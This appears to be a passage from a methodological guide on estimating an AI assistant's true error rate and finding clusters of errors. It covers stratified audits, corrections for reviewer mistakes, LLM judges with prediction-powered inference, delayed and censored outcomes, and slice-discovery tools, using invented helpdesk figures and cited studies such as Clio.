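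*Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (Hwang, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) describes how Microsoft now tells good abandonment from bad. Trained judges review the record of a whole search session, including a video, and decide whether the user succeeded. In a sample of 6,904 searches, they judged 53.2% of those without a click successful and 6.5% of those with a click unsuccessful. The sample deliberately included many difficult sessions, so these are not the rates for all searches.

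Judges can't watch every session, so the researchers trained a model to predict the judges' verdicts from user behaviour. When there is no click, the model's prediction is more favourable if the user spends time on the page, doesn't scroll down at once or scan far down, and doesn't reword the search the way struggling users do. No single sign is enough, since a user who stays a long time may be reading or confused.

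For searches without a click, the model had a balanced accuracy of 68%, compared with 45% for the previous rule. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that a method classifies correctly, so guessing scores 50%. The model still gets about a third of these cases wrong. Microsoft uses it alongside other measures, such as sessions per user, to compare large groups of users in experiments, where many errors can cancel out.

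Predicted good abandonment has already changed some decisions. One new method of ranking results increased clicks but lowered predicted good abandonment, and another did the reverse. In both cases the engineers investigated further instead of deciding on clicks alone.

The judges worked from what they could observe and did not ask users whether they had found what they needed. Someone who calmly reads a wrong answer and leaves can look just like someone who has read a right one, so somebody has to check the answer to tell them apart.

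### Combining reactions with checks of the answers

The helpdesk can borrow much of Microsoft's method. Two people should first read the same 200 chats and decide separately how each customer reacted. If their kappa is low, the definitions need revising before any model uses them. A language model can then label all the chats, and the two people can check a sample of its labels, including chats in which it found no reaction.

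Checking whether the answer was right requires separate evidence. Reviewers should see the customer's account and the company's policies, which they need to recognise a wrong refund date. They should not see the customer's last reaction, because a warm "thanks" could make them more lenient. Software can do some of this checking for every chat, for example by comparing each date the assistant quotes with the payment records.

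For silent customers, the company can apply the 14-day test it already uses for tickets and see who phones or writes again about the same problem. With 20,000 chats in a month, and reviewers checking 200 from each group, the results might look like this:

| What the customer did | Chats | Wrong answers in 200 checked | Wrong answers implied |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Objected or repeated the question | 3,000 | 110 | 1,650 |
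| Said thanks | 1,000 | 16 | 80 |
| Left silently, then made contact again | 2,400 | 70 | 840 |
| Left silently and did not return | 13,600 | 20 | 1,360 |

Answers that drew objections are the best source of examples, since 55% of them were wrong. The rest were right, and retraining the assistant on those would waste effort. As with disputed replies, reviewers should record the reason for each objection, such as an unclear explanation or a dislike of the policy.

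Among customers who never came back, one answer in ten was wrong. This group is so large that it received nearly as many wrong answers as the customers who objected. Reviewers should read its chats closely, because no complaint or second contact would have led anyone to them.

As with the dispute link, a redesign of the chat window can change how customers react even if the answers stay the same. Hwang and colleagues don't use their measure when an experiment affects whether the behavioural data it needs is available, and they recommend collecting fresh human labels from time to time. After any redesign, the helpdesk should likewise have people label a new sample before it compares the new figures with the old.

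## Estimating the true error rate from user signals

In the chat example, 15% of customers objected or repeated their question, but the reviewers' checks imply that about 20% of the answers were wrong (3,930 out of 20,000). A reversal rate, such as the share of categories that helpdesk staff change, is also a misleading estimate of the error rate, because staff change some correct categories and leave some wrong ones unchanged. Reviewers therefore have to check both the tickets whose category was changed and those whose category was not.

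### Auditing both groups

Suppose that in another month at the helpdesk, again with invented figures, staff change 8,000 of the assistant's 200,000 categories, or 4%. Reviewers check a random sample of 400 changed tickets and find that the assistant's category was wrong on 300, or 75%. They also check a random sample of 1,000 of the 192,000 unchanged tickets and find 30 errors, or 3%.

Pooling the samples would give 330 errors in 1,400 tickets, or 24%. That is far too high, because changed tickets make up 29% of the sample but only 4% of the traffic. The analyst should instead weight each group by its share of traffic, as with the sampling weights in the log:

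error rate = share changed × error rate among changed tickets + share unchanged × error rate among unchanged tickets

In symbols, with w for a group's share of traffic, p for its error rate in the audit, and the subscripts 1 for changed and 0 for unchanged:

e = w₁p₁ + w₀p₀ = 0.04 × 0.75 + 0.96 × 0.03 = 0.0588

The assistant gets about 5.9% of categories wrong. Changed tickets contribute 3 of those 5.88 percentage points, so reversals catch 51% of the errors.

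Another random draw would have given a slightly different answer. The variance measures by how much. For each group, the analyst multiplies the error rate by one minus the error rate, divides by the number of tickets audited (n), and multiplies by the square of the group's share of traffic. The variance of the estimate is the sum of the two results:

Var(e) = w₁²p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + w₀²p₀(1 − p₀)/n₀ = 0.00000075 + 0.00002682

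The square root of the total is about 0.0053. Multiplying that by 1.96 gives the usual 95% margin, so the error rate is 5.9%, give or take 1 point. The 51% is less certain and could plausibly be anywhere from 43% to 62%.

Unchanged tickets account for 97% of the variance. If reviewers checked all 8,000 changed tickets instead of 400, the margin would shrink only from 1.03 points to 1.02. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (Merad, Martinon and Raki, 2026) describes Neyman allocation, a standard rule that assigns audits to each group in proportion to its size multiplied by the standard deviation of its labels. With 1,400 audits, the helpdesk would check about 130 changed tickets and 1,270 unchanged ones, for a margin of 0.95 points. The gain is small, and the helpdesk might still prefer to audit 400 changed tickets because engineers want examples of errors.

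### A better signal from a worse assistant

Suppose the company then updates the assistant, and the next month's audit gives these results:

| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---:|---:|
| Categories that staff changed | 4% | 3% |
| Errors among changed tickets | 75% | 75% |
| Errors among unchanged tickets | 3% | 4.5% |
| True error rate | 5.9% | 6.6% |
| Share of errors that staff caught | 51% | 34% |
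| Wrong categories left in place | 5,760 | 8,730 |

The assistant now makes more mistakes and staff catch fewer of them, but a manager who saw only the first row would conclude that it had improved by a quarter. Perhaps staff have come to trust the assistant, or the new mistakes are harder to spot.

The old audit can't replace a new one. If the analyst combined the new 3% reversal rate with the old error rates of 75% and 3%, the estimate would be 5.2%, which also looks like an improvement.

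A new audit has to be large enough to detect the change. The number of unchanged tickets to audit for each version is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] ÷ (q − p)²

Here p is the old error rate among unchanged tickets and q is the new one. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change. With p at 3% and q at 4.5%, n is about 2,500. If reviewers audited only 1,000 tickets per version, they would detect the rise about 40% of the time.

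Showing that the overall error rate had risen from 5.9% to 6.6% would mean checking far more tickets, about 12,000 unchanged ones per version alongside 400 changed ones. The overall rise is only half as large as the rise in missed errors, because caught errors fell. The helpdesk should therefore test for missed errors directly. These errors also matter more to customers because they leave tickets with the wrong team.

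### Auditors who disagree or make mistakes

The example so far assumes that the reviewers are always right. Suppose instead that they miss 20% of the assistant's errors and wrongly object to 2% of its correct categories. Among 1,000 unchanged tickets with 30 real errors, they would find 24 of the errors and add about 19 false ones. The audit would give an error rate of 4.3% instead of 3%. When errors are rare, even a careful reviewer's false alarms can badly distort the result, because correct tickets far outnumber errors.

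If the team knows how often its reviewers make each kind of mistake, it can correct for them:

true rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (1 − miss rate − false-alarm rate)

In the example, (0.0434 − 0.02) ÷ (1 − 0.2 − 0.02) gives 3% again. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies this formula, which dates from 1978, to language models that grade answers. The helpdesk could estimate the reviewers' miss and false-alarm rates by having a senior colleague recheck every ticket the reviewers flagged and a random sample of the rest.

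Often no senior colleague is available to decide which verdict is right. The Dawid–Skene method, described in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), needs only several reviewers' verdicts on the same tickets. It estimates the right labels and each reviewer's error rates together, roughly by giving more weight to reviewers who tend to agree with the rest. It can't detect a mistake that all the reviewers share, such as an outdated understanding of the refund policy.

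Some disagreements are not mistakes. *Whose Gold?* (2026) reports that different pools of annotators disagree widely on individual items. At the helpdesk, the billing team may think that a customer who can't log in to download an invoice has a password problem, while the password team thinks it is a billing problem. The company has to decide whose judgement counts, preferably before the audit, and apply the same choice when it compares versions.

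### Language models as auditors

A language model could read all 192,000 unchanged tickets in a month, which no team of reviewers could do, but its raw count of errors may be far off. When Merad and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge 568 conversations from a public safety benchmark, it marked 65.5% as risky, while experts had marked about 52.5%.

An LLM judge's raw labels can be misleading even when the judge agrees closely with people. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated comparisons between equally good systems. With a biased judge, tests on yes-or-no labels found a false difference 37% of the time, instead of the intended 5%, even when the judge's agreement with people had a kappa of 0.81. In another constructed example, a judge that favoured long answers hid the benefit of a plainer writing style, although its scores agreed closely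 with human ones.

Prediction-powered inference combines the model's labels with a small human audit. A later version, PPI++, uses this formula:

estimate = human error rate in the sample + λ × (model's error rate on all tickets − model's error rate in the sample)

Suppose the model flags 6% of all unchanged tickets. In the random sample of 1,000, reviewers find 30 errors, and the model flags 58 tickets, including 24 of those 30. The model flags slightly less of the sample (5.8%) than of all unchanged tickets, so the sample probably contains slightly too few errors as well, and the formula raises the estimate a little.

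The weight λ determines how much the estimate relies on the model. The original method sets λ to 1, which gives an error rate of 3.2%. But the model disagrees with the reviewers on 40 tickets, and there are only 30 errors to find, so this estimate would be about as precise as one from 740 human audits, which is worse than using the audits alone. PPI++ uses the λ that minimises the variance, here about 0.4, which gives 3.1%.

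Arawjo gives a formula for how many human audits the combination is worth:

effective audits = n ÷ [1 − ρ²(1 − n/N)]

Here n is the number of human audits, N is the number of tickets the model labels, and ρ is the correlation between the model's labels and the reviewers'. At the helpdesk, ρ² is about 0.31, so 1,000 audits combined with the model's labels give an estimate as precise as about 1,450 audits alone. At that correlation, the 2,500 audits per version would fall to about 1,700. Arawjo advises aiming for a ρ² of at least 0.4 and not using the model below 0.2. In Merad and colleagues' test, 100 expert labels gave as much precision as 143 to 157 would have alone.

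These gains depend on drawing the audited tickets at random and not using them to improve the model's prompt. If an engineer rewrites the prompt to fix the disagreements, the model will look better on those tickets than on the rest, and the correction will be too small. Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels for each version, but 30 unchanged tickets would contain only one error on average, so the helpdesk needs many more labels.

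Each version also needs its own human labels, because a model may judge one version more accurately than another. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two language models on biology questions, with Gemma 4 31B as the judge. The first model was 4.8 points more accurate, but the judge's raw labels put it 11.5 points behind, and a correction that used the same human labels for both models put it 21.8 points behind. When Fiedler used PPI++ to correct each model with its own human labels, the first model came out ahead, but by an exaggerated 13.7 points, because the judge was too poor at recognising that model's mistakes.

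*Counting Under Disagreement* (2026) explains that when a model's confident labels are accepted and people read only the rest, any errors among the accepted labels stay in the total, and the margin of error doesn't reflect them. Under a lenient acceptance rule, people had nothing left to read in 3 of 30 test splits, so the calculated margin was zero however wrong the total was.

The team can still send most of its audits to the doubtful tickets if every ticket keeps some known chance of an audit and the analyst weights the results accordingly. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, tested such a method on people's choices between chatbot answers. It reached the target precision with about 870 human labels, while the best competing method needed about 1,100. The method also lets reviewers check the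 result as often as they like and stop once it is precise enough. Stopping that way with an ordinary margin of error makes the result look more certain than it is.

### Outcomes that arrive late

If the team waits for the outcome instead of asking a reviewer, it has to decide how long to wait. Notes for the course Stanford CS 329S (2022) mention a study by Twitter's advertising team that found most clicks on ads came within five minutes but some came hours later. A short wait gives quick results but counts some late clicks as no click. Card fraud takes much longer to show because customers typically have one to three months to dispute a payment, and a faulty fraud model could bankrupt a small shop in that time.

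In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a talk about fraud detection at the payments company Stripe, Manapat describes leaving out the most recent 60 days of payments when training and testing a model. This keeps undiscovered fraud from being counted as legitimate payments, but the test data is already two months old when the model goes live.

The helpdesk waits 14 days to see whether a customer writes again. At the end of the month, tickets closed on the 28th have had only a few days, so they will look better than tickets closed on the 1st. The team should compare tickets at the same number of days after closing. It can also project the final figure. If 60% of the customers who write again usually do so within three days, and 6% of all customers have written again by then, the team can expect about 10% to do so within the 14 days. But an update that made wrong answers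 more convincing might also make customers slower to notice them, and the projection would then be too low.

Reviewers can audit a ticket the day staff close it, so the team could use audits for early results and later check those results against what customers did.

### Outcomes that the decision prevents

A bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid the loan. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, met this problem while advising a company that made small loans. When the AI disagreed with a loan officer's decision, the company could look up whether the applicant had repaid only if the officer had granted the loan.

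The company can at least calculate the best and worst cases. In an invented example, an AI would approve 600 applicants. Officers had approved 450 of them, 27 of whom defaulted, and refused the other 150. The AI's default rate would be 4.5% if all 150 would have repaid and 29.5% if none would have, and the data alone can't narrow that range.

Real ranges can be wider still. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) describes a German bank that accepted 4,000 of 9,780 applications, and 169 of those borrowers defaulted. Depending on how many of the refused applicants would have defaulted, the default rate among all applicants could be anywhere from 2% to 61%. The bank had refused the people it thought most likely to default, so those it accepted are a poor guide to the rest. Banks often estimate the missing outcomes statistically, but the paper concludes that this bank's data can't show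 how much the two groups differ, which is the difference such an estimate has to correct for.

In 2012, the American lender LendingClub issued 53,367 loans and refused 337,277 applications, according to *Hidden Tails* (2026). Every loan went to someone with a credit score of at least 660, so that year's records can't show how people with lower scores would have repaid.

A randomised trial can answer part of the question. D'Amour explains a method by Ben-Michael and colleagues that randomly selects which applications the officer sees with the AI's advice. The groups with and without advice should therefore include the same proportion of people who would default. That unknown proportion cancels out when the company compares the groups, so the company can measure how much the advice improves officers' decisions. For an AI that would decide alone, the trial gives only a best and a worst case,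 but the range between them is narrower than either group would give by itself.

A more direct solution is to let some cases through on purpose. Manapat describes allowing a random 5% of the payments that Stripe's model would block. In his illustration, the model scores a million payments and would block 100,000, so 5,000 of those are allowed. Of these, 4,000 turn out to be fraudulent. Since the sample is one in 20, the model would have caught about 80,000 frauds in total. Another 10,000 frauds had low scores and went through. The model's recall, the share of all fraud it would catch, is therefore 80,000 ÷ 90,000, or about 89%.

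Those 4,000 frauds cost money, so Manapat suggests letting through many payments just above the threshold, where the model is least certain, and almost none with the highest scores. The analyst then weights each payment by the inverse of its chance of being let through, as with sampled log records. A lender running a similar experiment would also have to consider the customers left with debts they can't repay.

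The helpdesk could run this experiment with little effort. Suppose the assistant discards 10,000 messages a month as spam, and staff never see them, so they can't reverse any mistakes. If the software delivered a random 500 of those messages and staff found 15 from real customers, the assistant would be discarding about 300 genuine messages a month.

### When the uncorrected trend is good enough

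Audits cost time, and the reversal rate is free. Whether it can stand in for an audit depends on how staff behave:

reversal rate = error rate × share of errors that staff reverse + (1 − error rate) × share of right categories that staff reverse

In the month before the update, staff reversed 51% of the wrong categories and about 1% of the correct ones. If those rates hold and the error rate rises from 5.9% to 8%, the overall reversal rate will rise from 4% to about 5.1%. The trend in the reversal rate is good enough for deciding whether to investigate, as long as the interface, the staff and the mix of tickets have changed little.

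Staff habits changed after the update. An analyst who assumed that staff still caught 51% of errors would estimate an error rate of 3.9% from the 3% reversal rate, when the true figure was 6.6%. Lee and colleagues found in simulations that this kind of correction stayed accurate when the true rate changed, but they assumed that the judge's habits stayed the same.

The helpdesk can therefore watch reversals from day to day, but it needs a new audit before it compares two versions, reports an error rate, or claims an improvement. It should also audit unchanged tickets regularly, even when nothing seems wrong, because people will usually investigate a rise in reversals but probably won't investigate a fall.

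## Finding whether errors cluster on particular kinds of input

The helpdesk's overall error rate doesn't show where the errors are. In this invented example, staff change the category on 4% of the month's 200,000 tickets, but on 12% of the 2,000 tickets in Portuguese. If the Portuguese tickets did no worse than the others, the overall rate would only fall to 3.9%, a difference too small to notice.

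*Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (Chung, Kraska and colleagues, 2018) describes a model that used census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. Its average log loss, a penalty that grows as the predicted probabilities get further from the truth, was 0.35. Always predicting 50% would have given a loss of 0.69. The model's loss was 0.33 for people whose education ended with high school and 0.56 for people with doctorates. But only 400 of the 30,000 people had doctorates, so leaving them out would lower the average by less than 0.01.

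A few alerts caused nearly half of the overrides at Mayo Clinic, but errors aren't always so concentrated. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) sorted school maths problems by the skill they tested. After setting aside one skill on which accuracy was zero, they found only one other on which GPT-4o failed at least a third of the time. That skill accounted for 11% of the model's errors, and the rest were spread more thinly.

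### Slices that the team can name

The easiest slices to check are those the team can name in advance, such as a language, a device, a topic, a group of users or a version of the model. For each slice, the analyst compares the share of tickets whose category staff changed with the share among all other tickets. If staff move a ticket from billing to passwords, the analyst should count it under billing, where the assistant put it, because sorting by the final category would make the assistant look bad at passwords.

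Some problems appear only in combinations. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, mention a well-known finding from 2018 that leading companies' facial recognition was much less accurate for women with darker skin. An analyst who checked only sex or only skin colour would have underestimated the problem. At the helpdesk, the Portuguese tickets might divide like this:

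| Categories that staff changed | Phone app | Web form | Both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Portuguese | 225 of 1,500 (15%) | 15 of 500 (3%) | 240 of 2,000 (12%) |
| Other languages | 2,400 of 60,000 (4%) | 5,360 of 138,000 (3.9%) | 7,760 of 198,000 (3.9%) |
| All | 2,625 of 61,500 (4.3%) | 5,375 of 138,500 (3.9%) | 8,000 of 200,000 (4%) |

Comparing errors by device and language together suggests a problem with the app in Portuguese. An analyst who compared only devices would see almost nothing wrong, and one who compared only languages might conclude that the model is bad at Portuguese.

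### Four hundred comparisons

The number of slices grows quickly when conditions are combined. Twelve topics, ten languages, six teams of staff, two devices and two versions of the model make 32 slices, and pairing them adds 368 more. If the assistant did equally well on all 400, tests at the usual 5% level would still flag about 20 of them by chance. Chung and colleagues calculate that eight such tests have a 34% chance of producing at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95⁸). Combining three conditions would add 1,840 slices to the helpdesk's 400, and about 92 more false alarms.

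Suppose staff change 21 of 300 complaints in Dutch in a month. At the overall rate of 4%, they would have changed 12. If these tickets were no different from the rest, 21 or more changes would occur by chance in about one month in a hundred. That would be fairly convincing evidence of a real difference if the team had tested only this slice. But if it tested 400 slices, about four should look at least this unusual by chance.

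The strictest common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% limit by the number of tests. The new limit is 0.05 ÷ 400, or 0.000125, and the Dutch complaints' probability of 0.01 is about 80 times that. Staff would have had to change 27 of the 300 tickets for the slice to meet this limit. The correction keeps the chance of any false alarm among the 400 slices below 5%, but it misses many real problems in small slices.

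The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is more lenient, because it limits the expected share of false alarms among the slices it flags. The analyst sorts the 400 probabilities from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.000125, the second with twice that limit, the third with three times that limit, and so on. The analyst then finds the last probability that falls within its limit and flags that slice and every slice before it. The procedure would flag the Dutch complaints only if about 80 slices looked at least as unusual.

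The helpdesk should therefore treat the Dutch complaints as a lead. Somebody can read the 21 changed tickets in half an hour. If one customer sent 15 of them, the calculation wrongly counted them as independent cases. If most involve the same mix-up, the team has a more specific idea to test.

The team should then test only new Dutch complaints, because it picked the original 300 for their high number of changes. A single planned test needs no correction, so 19 changes in the next 300 tickets would be enough to confirm the problem. If staff really change 7% of these tickets, the team has about a 70% chance of seeing at least 19 changes, and two months of new tickets would raise its chance of confirming the problem above 90%. If the team follows up 20 slices at once, it should correct for 20 tests.

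### Searching a table

The team may not think of the condition that matters. *BehaviorBox* (2025) makes this point about language models, for which it is often hard to know in advance which groups of inputs to compare. A program can search for them instead. It needs a table with one row per ticket, a column for each known fact, and a column showing whether the category was wrong. It first puts numbers such as message length into ranges, since few messages have exactly the same length. The search then goes roughly as follows:

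1. Calculate the error rate for every single condition, such as "language is Portuguese".
2. Drop slices with too few tickets. Adding a condition can't make a slice bigger, so the program can also skip every combination that contains them.
3. Add a second condition to the remaining slices, then a third.
4. Leave out a combination if a simpler slice already shows the problem. "Portuguese tickets sent on a Monday" adds nothing if Portuguese tickets do badly all week.
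5. Test what is left, correct for the number of tests, and rank the results.

Slice Finder, the program that Chung and colleagues published in 2018, was an early version of this. It ranked slices with fewer conditions first and larger slices before smaller ones. A slice had to pass a significance test and also have a large enough effect size, because in a very large slice even a trivial gap is statistically significant:

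effect size = √2 × (average loss in the slice − average loss outside it) ÷ √(variance in the slice + variance outside it)

By a common rule of thumb, an effect size of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If the loss is 1 for a changed category and 0 for an unchanged one, the effect size is 0.30 for the Portuguese tickets and 0.13 for the Dutch complaints.

Later programs changed the order of the search and the way they scored slices. SliceLine (2021) scored each slice by combining its errors with its size, according to *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues, 2025). *AutoSlicer* (2022) extended the most suspicious slices first. But a program that searches a table can find only error patterns that the columns describe. If the assistant misfiles tickets in which the customer mentions two problems,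 the search won't find that pattern unless a column records how many problems each ticket mentions.

If the data has no column for a particular trait of the input, a language model can add one. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) describes SemSlicer, a tool that uses a language model to label every text by any criterion a person writes down, such as "mentions two problems". Somebody still has to think of the criterion, and the labels will contain mistakes that make the result less clear.

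Suppose the assistant misfiles 15% of tickets that mention two problems and 5% of the others. The language model is right about 70% of the tickets it labels "two problems" and 98% of the tickets it labels "one problem". The labelled slice will then have an observed error rate of 0.7 × 15% + 0.3 × 5%, or 12%, and the other tickets will have 5.2%. Gannamaneni and colleagues give a formula for recovering the true rate:

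true rate = [observed rate in the slice × 0.98 − observed rate outside it × (1 − 0.7)] ÷ (0.7 + 0.98 − 1)

This gives (0.12 × 0.98 − 0.052 × 0.3) ÷ 0.68, which is 15% again. The formula assumes that the labelling mistakes are unrelated to the assistant's mistakes. The researchers found that this wasn't always true for images. The assumption may also be wrong at the helpdesk, since a confusing ticket can mislead both models.

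### Grouping texts and images by similarity

Programs can also group texts or images without any columns. An embedding model turns each input into a long list of numbers, with similar lists for similar inputs. A program can then treat the lists as positions in space and look for inputs that lie close together. One common method, k-means, starts with a chosen number of centres and assigns every input to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average position of its inputs and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. An analyst can calculate each group's error rate and read examples from the group to see what they have in common.

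Groups formed this way tend to follow subject matter. All refund tickets might end up in one group even if the assistant fails only on gift card refunds. Domino, an influential method from 2022, therefore took errors into account when it grouped images. According to *CASPER* (2026), it also described each group automatically by choosing the ready-made phrase whose embedding was most similar to the group's.

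A group made this way has a high error rate partly because the program gathered errors into it. Suppose a model for self-driving cars recognises most stop signs in snow but misses some. The program may show an engineer 20 snowy photographs in which the model missed nearly every sign, and the engineer will conclude that snow is the problem.

Johnson and colleagues tested how often people draw such wrong conclusions. They showed 15 computer science students groups of photographs in which a model had often failed to detect an object, such as a train or a giraffe. Some groups came from Domino, some came from a similar program called PlaneSpot, and the rest were randomly chosen failures. The students described the kinds of photographs on which they thought the model did badly. The researchers then collected photographs that fitted each description. They counted a description as correct if the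 model's accuracy on those photographs was at least 20 percentage points below its usual accuracy for that object.

They found enough photographs to check 136 of the 180 descriptions. The students were right 73% of the time with Domino's groups, 49% with PlaneSpot's and 35% with random failures. Only Domino's advantage over random failures was statistically clear.

The students' descriptions were no more likely to be correct when a group looked consistent. Descriptions that fitted at least 15 of a group's 20 photographs were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions of the two programs' groups. Three students saw each group, and all three gave the same description for only a quarter of the groups. The students were not specialists in the subject, as helpdesk staff would be, but the results are still a good reason to check every description on new data.

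### Having language models describe the failures

Many newer methods have a language model describe each failure before a program groups them. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), a study of AI agents working together, did this for 700 failed conversations. GPT-4o-mini described what went wrong in each one, and the prompt suggested no types of failure, to avoid steering its answer. A program sorted the descriptions into 16 groups by their wording. The model then named the groups, but the researchers barred it from using vague words such as "communicate" and "verify". To check the resulting account of where conversations failed, they had a separate model judge every conversation without seeing the groups, and compared its judgements with those of three experts.

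*ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) embeds each question together with a description of the error, so that groups reflect how the model failed as well as the subject. A language model then receives a few typical failures from each group, along with failures from the group's edge, each paired with the most similar question that the tested model answered correctly. These pairs help it describe where the problem stops. At the helpdesk, they might show that the assistant misfiles refunds for gift cards but handles refunds to bank cards well, so the description would specify gift card refunds rather than refunds in general.

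ProbeLLM generates its own test questions with answers it can check, whereas the helpdesk would have to start with errors that its audits found. Some of those errors would not fit any group. In Huang and colleagues' results for five models, ProbeLLM set aside between 32% and 51% of failures as noise.

For images, *GH-ESD* (2025) uses a language model to propose likely failures and a second model, which can read images, to check which ones fit. *CB-SLICE* (2026) explains groups by the concepts that the failing model uses, such as "dark skin" in a model that diagnoses skin cancer. These explanations give better evidence about the cause, but the method works only for models that developers built to use such concepts.

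Stringham and colleagues tested several methods on groups of questions that they already knew a model often got wrong. A judge scored how well each method's descriptions matched the known groups, from 1 for no match to 5 for a perfect one. The simplest method, giving GPT-4o all the failures at once and asking what they had in common, had average scores from 2.9 to 4.5, depending on the model and the questions. An older method that grouped embeddings first never scored above 3.3. The researchers considered descriptions that scored 4 detailed enough to use, but those that scored 3 often left out something important and could mislead. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models would probably do better. The test covered only failures that people had already labelled by subject or skill, and these may be easier to describe than failures nobody has thought of.

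### Clio

Anthropic built Clio to study what people do with Claude without having staff read their conversations (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024). Claude reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what task the user wanted done, leaving out private details. Clio embeds the answers and groups them with k-means. Claude then writes a title and summary for each group from a sample of its members. Clio drops groups with too few users or conversations and removes summaries that contain private information. Analysts see only the remaining groups, arranged from broad subjects to narrow ones.

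In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations with known subjects, Clio put 94% in the right broad category, compared with 5% expected from guessing. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

Anthropic also used Clio to find clusters of errors in its safety classifiers, which flag conversations that may break its rules. For each group of conversations, it compared how often the classifiers flagged them with how concerning Claude judged them to be. The classifiers wrongly flagged people who wanted help with their CVs, probably because CVs contain many personal details. They also wrongly flagged the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters, but often missed translations of sexually explicit text. This method treats Claude's judgement as correct, so it can't reveal mistakes that Claude and the classifiers share.

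When Anthropic uses Clio for safety, the system keeps small groups of conversations and can link results to accounts. A few authorised employees may review conversations flagged for breaking the rules.

The system is now called Anthropic Insights, and in 2026 three outside research groups used it to study Claude's users. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) reports that a badly worded question can put conversations into misleading categories, and that such mistakes are hard to catch because nobody can read the original conversations. For example, if the question is what went wrong in each conversation, Claude will find a fault in every one. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) recommends always allowing the answer "nothing notable".

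Group sizes are also an unreliable measure of how common a problem is. Two runs on the same conversations produce different groups, and about a tenth of conversations cover several subjects but can belong to only one group. Anthropic therefore recommends counting problems using a classifier with fixed categories, and using the groups to learn what each category contains. It also points out that the original accuracy tests covered subjects of conversation, not judgements of how Claude behaved, so a helpdesk that used such a system to group errors would have to test those judgements itself.

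*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) showed that an attacker could get past the privacy protections and extract private medical details from artificial conversations in a local copy of the system. Outside testers hired by Anthropic, however, could not identify any user from the published groups.

### Clusters of errors and clusters of vigilance

If a slice has a high reversal rate, the assistant may be making more errors there, or the people who handle it may be more careful. Suppose two helpdesk teams each receive 10,000 tickets, and the assistant misfiles 5% of each team's tickets. One team corrects 80% of the errors and the other 40%. The table also includes 10,000 tickets in Finnish, which staff can read only in machine translation. For simplicity, it assumes that nobody changes a correct category.

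| Slice | True error rate | Share of errors corrected | Reversal rate | Errors left in place |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Careful team | 5% | 80% | 4% | 100 |
| Hurried team | 5% | 40% | 2% | 300 |
| Tickets in Finnish | 12% | 10% | 1.2% | 1,080 |

A manager who ranked the slices by reversals would send engineers to work on the careful team's tickets. A program that searched the same data for slices would produce the same error. The Finnish tickets would look best, although the assistant is more than twice as likely to misfile them. If the translation turns a question about an invoice into one about a password, the wrong category will look right to staff reading the translation.

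Errors that users don't notice are hard to measure in live products, but people seem to foresee an AI's mistakes better on some subjects than on others. In a study of 20 people by Stringham and colleagues, participants' accuracy at anticipating a language model's failures was 13% for questions on general facts and 67% for questions on business ethics. The test had only 20 questions spread over about 15 subjects, so one or two unusual questions may explain the difference. After the researchers taught participants about the model's weaknesses, 18 of the 20 did better overall, but participants did worse on some subjects, including statistics and machine learning. Training staff to look for known errors could therefore change which kinds of input appear free of errors. Potts and Sudhof found that the types of failure in chat logs also vary by subject.

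The helpdesk can compare the two teams fairly by assigning new tickets to them at random. Both teams would then face about the same error rate, so any lasting gap in reversals would come from the staff. The helpdesk can't randomly assign the language a customer writes in, so to compare languages, reviewers have to audit both changed and unchanged tickets in each one and combine the results as they would for the whole helpdesk.

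Reviewers who read Finnish would find about 11 errors in every 100 unchanged Finnish tickets, so even a small audit of those tickets would expose the problem. But a general audit of 1,000 unchanged tickets would include only about 50 in Finnish. The team should therefore draw extra tickets from small slices, particularly those where staff are unlikely to spot a mistake, and weight the results to correct for this when it estimates the overall error rate. Comparing the two teams requires a larger audit. Reviewers would have to check nearly 800 unchanged tickets from each team for an 80% chance of detecting that one leaves more errors behind.

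### Confirming a cluster and finding its cause

Suppose a language model reads a batch of errors and suggests that the assistant misfiles tickets in which customers forward an old email below their own message. The team should first write a rule that doesn't depend on whether the assistant was right, such as "the ticket contains an earlier email below the customer's text," then collect tickets that arrived after the search, some that fit the rule and some that don't. Reviewers decide the right category for each ticket without seeing the assistant's choice. If the true error rates are 18% with a forwarded email and 5% without, about 90 tickets of each kind give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

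If only one ticket in 50 contains a forwarded email, people would have to read about 4,500 tickets to find 90 that do. A language model can instead select likely ones for a person to check, along with a sample of those it rejected. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) reduced this work further by having a person label mainly the cases that a program classified with the least confidence. For several slices of toxic comments, the program identified which comments belonged to the slice with competitive accuracy after a person had labelled only 2% to 10% of the data.

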